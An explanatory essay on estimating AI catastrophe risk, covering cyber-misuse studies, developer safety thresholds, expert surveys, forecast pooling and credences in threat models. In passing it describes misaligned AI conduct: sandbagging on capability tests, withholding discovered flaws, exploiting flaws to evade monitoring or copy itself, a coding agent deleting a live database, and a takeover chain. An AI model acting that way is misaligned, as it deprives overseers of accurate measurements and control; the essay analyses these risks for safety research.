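The best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in email fraud by amateurs. A model that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase the damage further. AI mainly increased the number of attacks in some scenarios and mainly made them more effective in others. It did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

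Murray and colleagues invited 43 human experts, and nine accepted. Those nine made estimates only for the scenario of ransomware against small firms, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, each of them the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional profile, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

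Humans and simulated experts both estimated the small-firm scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. When multiplied together, these differences could make the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans also disagreed among themselves, especially about quantities. One apparently overlooked the baseline for a world without AI and gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of it.

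In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the way the study computes averages. For a quantity such as a ransom, the average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely to be 100 but could be anything from 50 to 1,000, which makes the average about 242. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 100 but gives a range of only 50 to 150, the average drops to 100 and the estimated risk falls by more than half.

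The study also assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards, and it ignores defenders' use of AI on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Ignoring defenders is a serious omission for a net risk score, because better defence is the main way a capability could reduce misuse risk. Murray and colleagues think their results can help prioritise risks, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

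### Expected harm as a threshold

AI companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to express these thresholds in a common unit. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on additional expected harm, while Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no threshold. These differences mattered for two models that appeared that April. On a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, but only GPT-5.5 crossed a threshold in its developer's framework.

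For misuse, Anterola and colleagues use the same kind of multiplication as the SaferAI researchers. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year (plausibly $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divide that cost among ten pathways. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million of damage per success. They assume a model like Mythos Preview would add 10 per cent more attempts, and that 60 per cent of these would succeed, as on the simulated network. The 3,000 additional successes would cause $12 billion of damage a year. The total over all ten pathways is $67.9 billion a year if the developer offers the model to the public.

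They then adjust each pathway for *exposure*, the harm under a given form of access relative to public access.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with files to download and modify | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
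| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare their estimates with $1 billion, the damage at which California law treats a single incident as catastrophic. The estimate for public access exceeds that even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. The comparison is loose because the estimates add up a year of mostly small incidents. They also chose the exposure figures and the division into pathways themselves, to illustrate the method.

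Most of the total does not depend on the capability that the simulated network measures. About $50 billion comes from high-volume crime such as email fraud and simple malware, and would remain even if the model never completed the simulated attack. The paper also contains a second, step-by-step estimate of the success rate for attacks on large companies, which is 8.4 per cent instead of 60. The calculation counts only extra attacks. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from the assumed 50 per cent to 60, that would add another $20 billion.

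Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero. As a check, they also consider a case in which defensive AI cancels everything that AI adds to high-volume crime, which leaves about $18 billion of added harm. But defenders can use AI against existing crime too. If defensive AI prevented about 12 per cent of all losses, old and new, the capability would have no net effect on total losses, and if it prevented more, the capability would reduce them. Neither study estimates the percentage defensive AI would prevent, which determines whether the entry is positive or negative.

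#### Biological weapons and AI research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula, with casualties in place of dollars, and conclude that there is too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. An analyst can check an estimate of cybercrime against breach reports and victim surveys, but there have been effectively no attempts at a sophisticated biological attack, nobody has observed a complete success, and the death toll is hypothetical.

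AI models already do very well on questions about the planning stage, but the practical obstacles remain. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting through the planning stage from 50 to 100 per cent, while the later stages together succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The overall chance doubles, but only from 0.005 to 0.01 per cent. Anterola and colleagues find some reassurance in such bottlenecks, though they expect laboratory automation to erode them. The reassurance also depends on severity, because if a success would kill 50 million people, that small increase adds 2,500 expected deaths per attempt.

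Trials that cover most of an attack are scarce. In Anthropic's trials, participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model may also have done worse because it detected that it was being tested.

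Automated AI research has no precedent and no single pathway to harm, so the paper measures the speed of AI progress instead. The proposed threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at that pace would produce fifteen months' worth of progress, a year more than normal. Anthropic's own threshold, double speed for a year, also yields an extra year. On an index that merges many benchmarks, Anthropic's models used to gain about 16 points a year. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the rate was about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier pace and below the proposed fivefold threshold.

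The measure can detect faster research only after the model causing it exists, and it doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe. An evaluator can use it as a warning, but would still have to judge how much faster progress increases the danger before adding anything to the weighted sum.

### Does the best-measured pathway get too much weight?

The entries in a net risk score therefore rest on very unequal evidence. There are decades of records on cyberattacks, while estimates for biological attacks depend on experts imagining events that have not happened. Murray and colleagues hope to extend their procedure to loss of control over AI, but acknowledge that a baseline without AI does not apply straightforwardly there. They do not claim that the procedure works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, which leaves much of the entry for structural risks without a method of estimation.

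Poor evidence is a reason to widen the range around an estimate, not to move the estimate towards zero. Leaving out whatever is hard to measure amounts to entering zero for it. In the worked example, the misuse entry alone counts against the training method, but the full sum favours it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise current risk assessment for quantifying what there is data on rather than what matters causally.

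Once every entry is filled in, an error of one tenth in the misalignment effect changes the sum by 4.8 million expected deaths, 21 times the whole misuse entry. By comparison, $67.9 billion of cybercrime would add little to the sum, since it is equivalent to about 6,800 deaths at an illustrative $10 million per life. Cyberattacks, the best-measured pathway, therefore get too much weight when evaluators count only what they can measure and almost none when the sum includes extinction, and measuring them more precisely would fix neither problem.

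Misalignment can also make measurements of misuse wrong. A misaligned model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and every estimate based on its scores would be too low. Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. Murray and colleagues expect that in a fuller risk model, the probability of such underestimates would matter more than any other parameter.

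#### Unsolved problems in risk modelling

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list the field's open questions. Experts do not agree on which kind of risk model suits which danger. Most risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Accounting for these correlations quickly becomes laborious, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. Most risk models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

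Analysts can cover only some of the possible scenarios, so many of their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help in choosing between safety measures, but it cannot show that a system is safe. Using language models as experts is circular because it relies on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems. Nobody can check a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against the outcome. The workshop also left open who should build the models, who should audit them, and how to protect companies that disclose a danger before they have a remedy.

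One suggestion from the workshop is to compare several imperfect models. If two models disagree about annual damage but both rank one safety measure above another, the ranking may be enough to make a decision. Such agreement is less reassuring if the models leave out the same factor, as both cyber studies leave out defenders.

#### What developers commit to

A good risk estimate is of limited use to a company that has not decided how much risk it will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. They argue that a company should state the maximum risk it will tolerate as a probability and severity of harm. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining such a limit, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable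 conditions.

The median overall score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do.

Several companies also use competitors' models as a baseline for judging their own models' risk. Each company can then find that its release adds little to what is already available, while the combined risk keeps growing. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

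### AI that finds security flaws

The ability to find flaws in software and cryptography affects the score in conflicting ways, because defenders can repair the flaws, attackers can exploit them, and a misaligned AI system could use them to escape control. AI already finds many software flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite a project in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They also report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD on its own.

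The effect on misuse depends partly on whether anyone uses the flawed system yet. Suppose an AI model finds a weakness in a proposed standard for digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. If nobody has deployed the standard, the discovery almost certainly reduces the risk of misuse, because attackers have nothing to break and defenders avoid adopting it.

But attackers may be able to run the same kind of search. If it cost a hypothetical $100,000, governments and some criminal groups could afford to use a comparable model against cryptography already in use.

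Weaknesses in deployed systems are harder to judge. If a company testing an unreleased model discovers a weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the company can warn the government and withhold its method, but everyone who relies on that cryptography still has to replace it.

Here defenders benefit only once they have replaced the weak cryptography, and attackers may find the weakness first. Let r be the chance per year that an attacker finds it, and T the number of years that replacement takes. The chance that an attacker finds it in time is

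1 − (1 − r)^T.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI r is 1 per cent and replacement takes ten years, so the chance is 9.6 per cent. With AI, defenders learn of the weakness early and replace the cryptography in two years. If only vetted people can use the AI and r rises to 2 per cent, the chance falls to 4 per cent. If anyone can use it and r rises to 20 per cent, the chance rises to 36 per cent. Whether the capability lowers or raises the risk therefore depends on who can use it. Keeping the weakness secret helps only for a limited time if another company's model can find it too.

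#### More attacks or better ones

AI may help some attackers mainly by letting them launch more attacks, not new kinds of attack. In the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, the number of attacks rose most for email fraud by amateurs and for data theft with purchased login details. Attackers could increase their volume by combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

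Anterola and colleagues also attribute most of the added harm to high-volume crime, though they acknowledge that this follows from how they divided the baseline. If volume does matter most, a model's success on the hardest tests is a poor guide to the damage it will do.

#### How restricted access changes each effect

Suppose that under public access a capability lets attackers add harm A, lets defenders prevent harm D, and adds expected harm M from misaligned systems, all in the same unit. Restricting access multiplies each by a different factor:

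net effect = a × A − d × D + m × M.

Vetting customers is meant to make *a* small. The estimates of Anterola and colleagues imply that it cuts the added harm from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion, which gives an *a* of about 0.005. The researchers assume that vetting stops nearly all amateurs but leaves the most capable states with 9 per cent of the harm they could do under public access, because states can pose as legitimate customers. Resale could undo much of this reduction. If it left the high-volume attackers with 2 per cent of the harm they could do under public access, the added harm would be about $1.2 billion, above the $1 billion yardstick. Vetting also does nothing about open models that attackers already have.

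The factor for defenders, d, should fall less if the developer chooses its customers well. When a large software company repairs a flaw, millions of its users benefit without using the AI model themselves. But a hospital that runs its own ageing software may get no help unless it also passes the vetting. If D were $50 billion and vetting preserved half of it, the first two terms would change from a net harm of $17.9 billion under public access to a net benefit of about $24.7 billion.

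Vetting customers barely changes m, because a misaligned model does not need a customer account. It could look for flaws in the developer's own computers and use them to evade monitoring or copy itself elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues estimate near-zero harm from internal use, but their estimate covers misuse by staff, intrusion and theft of the model, not the model's own actions. Keeping a model inside the company could raise m if employees give it more access to sensitive systems than customers would. To lower m, the developer has to restrict what the model can reach, for instance by running it on isolated machines.

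Developers can also use the capability to find and fix flaws in their own systems before a misaligned model exploits them. This protects the systems only if the model searching for flaws reports all of them, and a misaligned model might withhold some.

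## Credence in a threat model: the numbers available and whether they mean anything

The net risk score needs a credence for each threat model as well as a conditional effect. Expert surveys usually report probabilities of catastrophe rather than credences in individual threat models.

### Three meanings of "the probability of misalignment"

"The probability of misalignment" can mean confidence that the mechanism is real, which is the credence c in the formula. It can also mean the probability that this mechanism will cause a catastrophe by some date or, in discussions of a particular capability, the probability that that capability makes the difference between catastrophe and safety.

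In the worked example, the evaluator had a credence of 0.3 in the misalignment threat model, and the training method lowered the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if that model was correct. Suppose that chance fell from 10 to 8 per cent. The overall probability of a misalignment catastrophe is then 0.3 × 10, or 3 per cent, without the method and 2.4 per cent with it, so there is a 0.6 per cent chance that the method prevents a catastrophe.

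So 30, 3 and 0.6 per cent can all describe one person's beliefs, and confusing them can reverse a verdict. If an evaluator found the 3 per cent in a survey and entered it as the credence, the misalignment entry would shrink from −48 million to −4.8 million expected deaths, and the total would change from −7.775 million to about +35 million.

A survey's probability of catastrophe is still useful to an evaluator who knows the capability's relative effect on the risk. If the survey gives 3 per cent and the capability cuts the risk by a fifth, the reduction is 0.6 percentage points, whatever the credence in the mechanism. But the evaluator cannot infer that credence from the 3 per cent. It could be 0.3, with a one in ten chance of catastrophe if the mechanism is real, or 0.9, with a one in thirty chance.

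### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the other participants' answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications.

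Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. Of the experts, 125 had expertise in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 in environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something less tangible on the same scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

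The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
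| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

For misalignment, the average was about 17 per cent under business as usual and 9 per cent with mitigations.

The intervals show how much an average might have varied if the researchers had recruited other, similar experts. They don't show how sharply individual experts disagreed about the likelihood of catastrophes, or how far the whole panel might be from the truth. Even so, the intervals overlap so much that the study gives little reason to rank weapons and cyberattacks above power centralization.

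These percentages should not be added together, because the risks overlap. The category of dangerous capabilities covers mass harm from misuse, misalignment or accidents, so an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows. Competitive dynamics is largely a cause of the other dangers. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. It would be at least 85 per cent if those 18 risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5 per cent if the risks always occurred together.

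The threshold is also low compared with extinction. Anterola and colleagues estimated that one capable model open to the public would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion in about eighteen months even if nobody died. An evaluator who multiplied 21 per cent by 8 billion deaths would therefore be using the probability of crossing this threshold as if it were the probability of extinction.

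Saeri and colleagues say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart, but specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do, perhaps most of all about the risks they study.

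### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 *superforecasters*, chosen for their record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts. The tournament rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three quarters of them answered 1 per cent or less. Few participants changed their minds after months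 of argument.

The institute has since checked some of the short-range forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent chance, and experts 24.6 per cent, to the progress AI made on four tests. One test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

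This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because participants were too optimistic about green technology. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk.

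The errors about AI matter mainly for threat models that depend on very capable systems. A forecaster who thought such systems were unlikely this century has reason to raise their estimate of the danger, but one who already expected them and thought they would be easy to control has much less reason to.

### How far definitions explain the gap

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasts from the tournament and a related exercise, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Their panel's estimate of 17 per cent for misalignment is about 50 to 1,700 times as high. But the earlier forecasts were for a catastrophe that killed 800 million people, while the Delphi panel's definition required only a million deaths or one of the other harms.

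If each tenfold increase in the death toll makes a catastrophe three times less likely, raising the threshold from 1 million to 800 million deaths lowers a probability of 17 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If each tenfold increase makes a catastrophe ten times less likely, the probability falls to 0.02 per cent. The change of threshold alone could therefore account for most or possibly all of the gap.

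This assumption suits epidemics better than an AI takeover, which might kill either very few people or nearly everyone. A public forecasting platform provides better evidence. It asked whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, and Saeri and colleagues report that their panel's judgments were within a factor of ten of such estimates. Most of the disagreement therefore disappears when the thresholds are closer.

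Some of the difference between the estimates comes from who was asked. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters forecast the same outcome by the same date, and their medians differed by a factor of eight. Timing may matter too, since the tournament ended just before chatbots became popular and the Delphi panel answered three years later.

### What neither exercise measured

Neither group of researchers asked how a capability would change the danger. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Delphi study, reports in its *Severity likelihood heatmap* that experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a named risk over five years.

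The difference between the two scenarios is the closest thing to an estimate of an effect. Experts put the probability of a misalignment catastrophe 8 points lower with mitigations, and the probability of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks 9 points lower. But each expert had to imagine what the mitigations were, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different people may have imagined different policies. A fall of 8 points for an unspecified bundle of measures is weak evidence of what one training method would do.

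A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why the missing comparison is hard to supply. An astronomer can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural starting point, because companies already work on making their systems controllable so they can sell them. A forecast of AI catastrophe includes a guess about how much of this work will happen anyway, so an evaluator who adds the benefit of a new safety technique may count some of that benefit twice.

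### Combining forecasters who disagree

An evaluator with several conflicting forecasts also has to choose how to combine them. Take three people whose probabilities of extinction match the AI experts' quartiles and median in the tournament: 0.25, 3 and 12 per cent. Their arithmetic mean is

(0.25 + 3 + 12) / 3 = 5.1 per cent.

The main alternative uses *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 12 per cent has odds of 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.136. The geometric mean of the three odds is the cube root of their product:

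(0.00251 × 0.0309 × 0.136)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0219.

Converted back into a probability, this is 2.1 per cent.

Now suppose that the three were forecasting extinction through misalignment, and that the training method in the worked example cuts that danger by a fifth. Arithmetic pooling gives a misalignment entry of −81 million expected deaths, which brings the total to about −41 million if the other entries stay the same. Geometric pooling gives an entry of −34 million and a total of about +6 million. Whether the method lowers or raises expected deaths overall therefore depends on how the evaluator averages the same three opinions.

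Extremely low forecasts affect the geometric pool more, while extremely high ones affect the arithmetic mean more. A fourth forecaster who answers one in a million lowers the arithmetic mean only to 3.8 per cent but lowers the geometric pool to 0.18 per cent. An answer of 90 per cent instead raises the arithmetic mean to 26 per cent and the geometric pool to 9 per cent.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that arithmetic means are misleading when uncertainty about conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. In an online discussion of the paper, someone who had defended the geometric mean of odds as a default agreed that arithmetic means also had a reasonable argument behind them.

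How to combine different risk estimates depends on what they represent. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI is fairly easy to control, which would make the risk of catastrophe 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is very hard to control, which would make the risk 50 per cent. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.9 per cent. A weighted geometric mean of the odds gives only 1.6 per cent, and using it would understate the expected deaths, most of which come from the less likely case.

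The case for the geometric mean of the odds is stronger when the numbers are different people's opinions. If everyone learns something that doubles their odds, the geometric mean doubles too, so the evaluator gets the same result by combining the opinions before or after the news. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities lacks this property. But the geometric mean gives great influence to a very low answer, which may reflect overconfidence rather than better information.

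The two exercises also pool answers differently, which affects the comparison between them. The Delphi figures are arithmetic means, while the tournament figures are medians. A few high answers could therefore make the Delphi panel look more worried than its typical member was. In the three-person example, the mean is 5.1 per cent and the median is 3 per cent.

### No reference class and no track record

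Combining forecasts helps only if they contain information. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasts of AI extinction contain enough of it to guide public policy. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a threat's probability is to count similar past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

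Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur, even though nobody has recorded one that ended a civilisation. No comparable theory connects computing power, company decisions and government policy to human extinction.

A forecaster with neither comparable past events nor a theory to work from can still ask people to trust their judgment because of their past success. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for two reasons. Good election forecasts are no evidence of skill at predicting an AI takeover, and ordinary scoring barely penalises people for exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that they report 1 per cent whenever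 the true figure is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

That calculation overstates the difficulty, because the two forecasters agree on 99 per cent of the events. An examiner could test them only on rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the 1 per cent estimates were accurate, the chance of none happening would be only 5 per cent. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose a large exaggeration, although accuracy in forecasting rare earthquakes or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

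Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI is world-changing are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider possible reasons for underestimation, since they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom. But they also predict in their essay that restricting AI development would increase existential risk. One reader objected that if the forecasts are so unreliable, this prediction is no better founded than the ones they reject.

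They accept that one can in principle assign a probability to a unique event, and that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they argue that a government owes the public an explanation when it imposes burdens, and that "a panel's average was 3 per cent" is not enough. This objection is weaker for a company choosing a training method for its own model, though outsiders who would bear the risk could reasonably ask for an explanation too.

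### Vague claims and overlapping categories

A deeper problem is that people may be forecasting different things. The Delphi study defined misalignment broadly enough to include any AI system that acts against its users' goals. One participant gave the example of a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database. On that reading, misalignment is certainly real, because it has already happened. Another participant thought that AI systems could not yet form goals of their own, and if misalignment requires such goals, the credence might be close to zero. More precise estimates would not resolve this difference in definition.

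The definition of power centralization is similarly broad. It covers concentrations of wealth and influence that spread AI's benefits unfairly, whereas the worked example concerned a permanent seizure of power. What counts as misuse also varies between surveys. *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* describes an earlier expert survey whose misuse category left out war. In the Delphi study, one expert counted casualties from AI-guided drones in Ukraine as harm from dangerous capabilities.

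Making a question precise can solve this, but sometimes it removes what made the question interesting. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the aggregate forecast for human–machine intelligence parity before 2040 was 96 per cent, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition was too weak for governments to learn much from it.

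In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by giving them a goal and letting them pursue it. After that first step, an AI system that steals money because a criminal told it to may do exactly the same things as one that steals money for its own ends.

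The technical defences are similar too. Monitoring an AI system for bad behaviour requires much of the same equipment as monitoring its users. Checking whether a system is waiting for a chance to betray its developers is like checking whether someone has planted a *backdoor* in it, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. But Ngo sees large differences within each category. For example, publishing a model's code and internal settings might help terrorists make biological weapons, but if the main threat is a state that will have powerful AI anyway, it might help other countries defend themselves.

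He suggests thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately. He thinks that most of the time nobody needs to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge. The coalition's size matters more, because small coalitions make it dangerous to spread AI widely, while large ones make it dangerous to concentrate it.

Relabeling the threats should not change the net risk score, as long as the new labels cover the same events once each. In the worked example, the training method lowers the probability of an AI takeover by 0.6 percentage points and raises the probability of a permanent seizure of power by people by 0.5 points. Combining the two into one row for coalitions gives a change of −0.1 points. At 8 billion deaths, that is 8 million fewer expected deaths, the same as the sum of the two separate entries.

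But an evaluator who started with the combined row would find it much harder to estimate that −0.1, because exact obedience strengthens a coalition that humans lead and weakens one that AI systems lead. When the capability is an openly published model, the coalition's size may matter more than who leads it. Ngo shows that the usual categories don't suit every decision, but he gives no reason to abandon categories altogether. The evaluator should divide the dangers wherever the capability's effects differ.

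### Defining credence by bets and scores

One reply to the charge that these credences are meaningless is to define them by behaviour. If someone would pay at most £3 for a ticket worth £100 if a catastrophe happens, their credence is 3 per cent. This gives the number a meaning even without a reference class, and someone whose prices are inconsistent can lose money whatever happens.

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but a worried person could borrow £100 now and promise to repay more in 2030 if humanity survives. If their credence in extinction by then is 10 per cent, they break even at a repayment of £111, ignoring ordinary interest. A sceptic who lends the money with a credence of 1 per cent breaks even at £101. Both would expect to gain from any repayment between those sums. The loan is an imperfect measure of credence because their choices would also depend on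 how much they wanted money now and whether the sceptic trusted the borrower.

A bet also needs a rule for deciding who won, so the bettors have to replace "AI goes badly" with an outcome a third party could check. The Delphi threshold of a million deaths would work, but bettors would probably disagree about whether "civilizational-scale" harm to democracy had occurred.

Forecasters similarly treat a credence as a prediction to be scored. For distant outcomes, the tournament used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. This has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it assumes more effort brings people closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to find, participants may score higher by copying the published medians from the last tournament, and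 the forecasts would converge without becoming more accurate.

Bets and scores therefore show that a credence in extinction has meaning, but not that it has any foundation, because a person can sincerely bet on a guess.

### Breaking the threat model into steps

Another reply is that a forecast of catastrophe contains smaller forecasts, some of which people can check. Here is an invented chain for misalignment, in which each probability assumes the earlier steps:

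- By 2100, someone builds an AI system capable of overpowering humanity: 80 per cent.
- Training leaves it with goals that lead it to seek power: 30 per cent.
- Its developers fail to notice and correct this in time: 50 per cent.
- It tries to take over and succeeds: 25 per cent.

Multiplying the 30 per cent credence in the threat model by the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if that model is correct gives 3 per cent. The 10 per cent is the product of the other three steps.

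Suppose a sceptic accepts every step except the first, which they put at 10 per cent. Their answer is 0.375 per cent. I chose these numbers so that the two results match the medians of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters, whose real reasons were more varied.

 If disagreements really took this form, they would be about how capable AI will become, and events would gradually settle them.

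Forecasters can predict AI test results fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results on most of the tests it examined. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, probably partly because some participants did not extend the existing trend. Forecasters can find and correct mistakes like this.

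The later steps are harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' explanations and found no quantitative models behind them, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. They also cite a follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview beyond AI. Small errors also compound from one step to the next, as they do in the cyberattack estimates.

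Breaking the forecast into steps gives the first step a track record and shows where people disagree about the rest. It also separates the credence in the mechanism from the probability of catastrophe, which neither the Delphi study nor the tournament did. But the estimate still depends on steps for which there is little evidence.

### Deciding without a number

A company that refuses to state a credence must still decide whether to use a training method, and either choice treats some dangers as more important than others.

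In the worked example, the method adds 40.225 million expected deaths through misuse and the seizure of power, but prevents 160 million if the misalignment threat model is correct. The break-even credence in that model is therefore 40.225 / 160, or about 25 per cent. An evaluator who accepts the other numbers and wants to minimise expected deaths should use the method if their credence is above that, and doesn't need to decide whether it is 30 or 60 per cent.

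This reply works against anyone who thinks that leaving out the numbers makes a decision neutral, but it is weaker as a defence of any particular credence. A company that rejects the method may think misalignment unlikely, but it may equally doubt that the method works or consider dictatorship worse than extinction. Its choice shows at most which option it expects to be less harmful overall. It may not show even that if the company follows a rule other than minimising expected deaths, such as refusing to impose certain risks on people who have not agreed to them.

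Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. An evaluator doesn't need a precise credence when such a policy exists, but if the best choice changes within the range, they need either a rule for acting on a range of credences or a single number.

The training method is a case of the second kind. If the threat model is correct, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so a credence of 25 per cent in the model corresponds to an overall risk of 2.5 per cent. The AI experts' median of 3 per cent is just above that, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is well below it. The two groups' accuracy on short-range questions is almost no help in choosing between their estimates.

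## Putting different catastrophes on one scale of severity

Two evaluators who agree on every credence and every conditional effect can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how bad the catastrophes are. The worked example provisionally gave a permanent seizure of power the same severity as extinction, and a different severity can change the conclusion.

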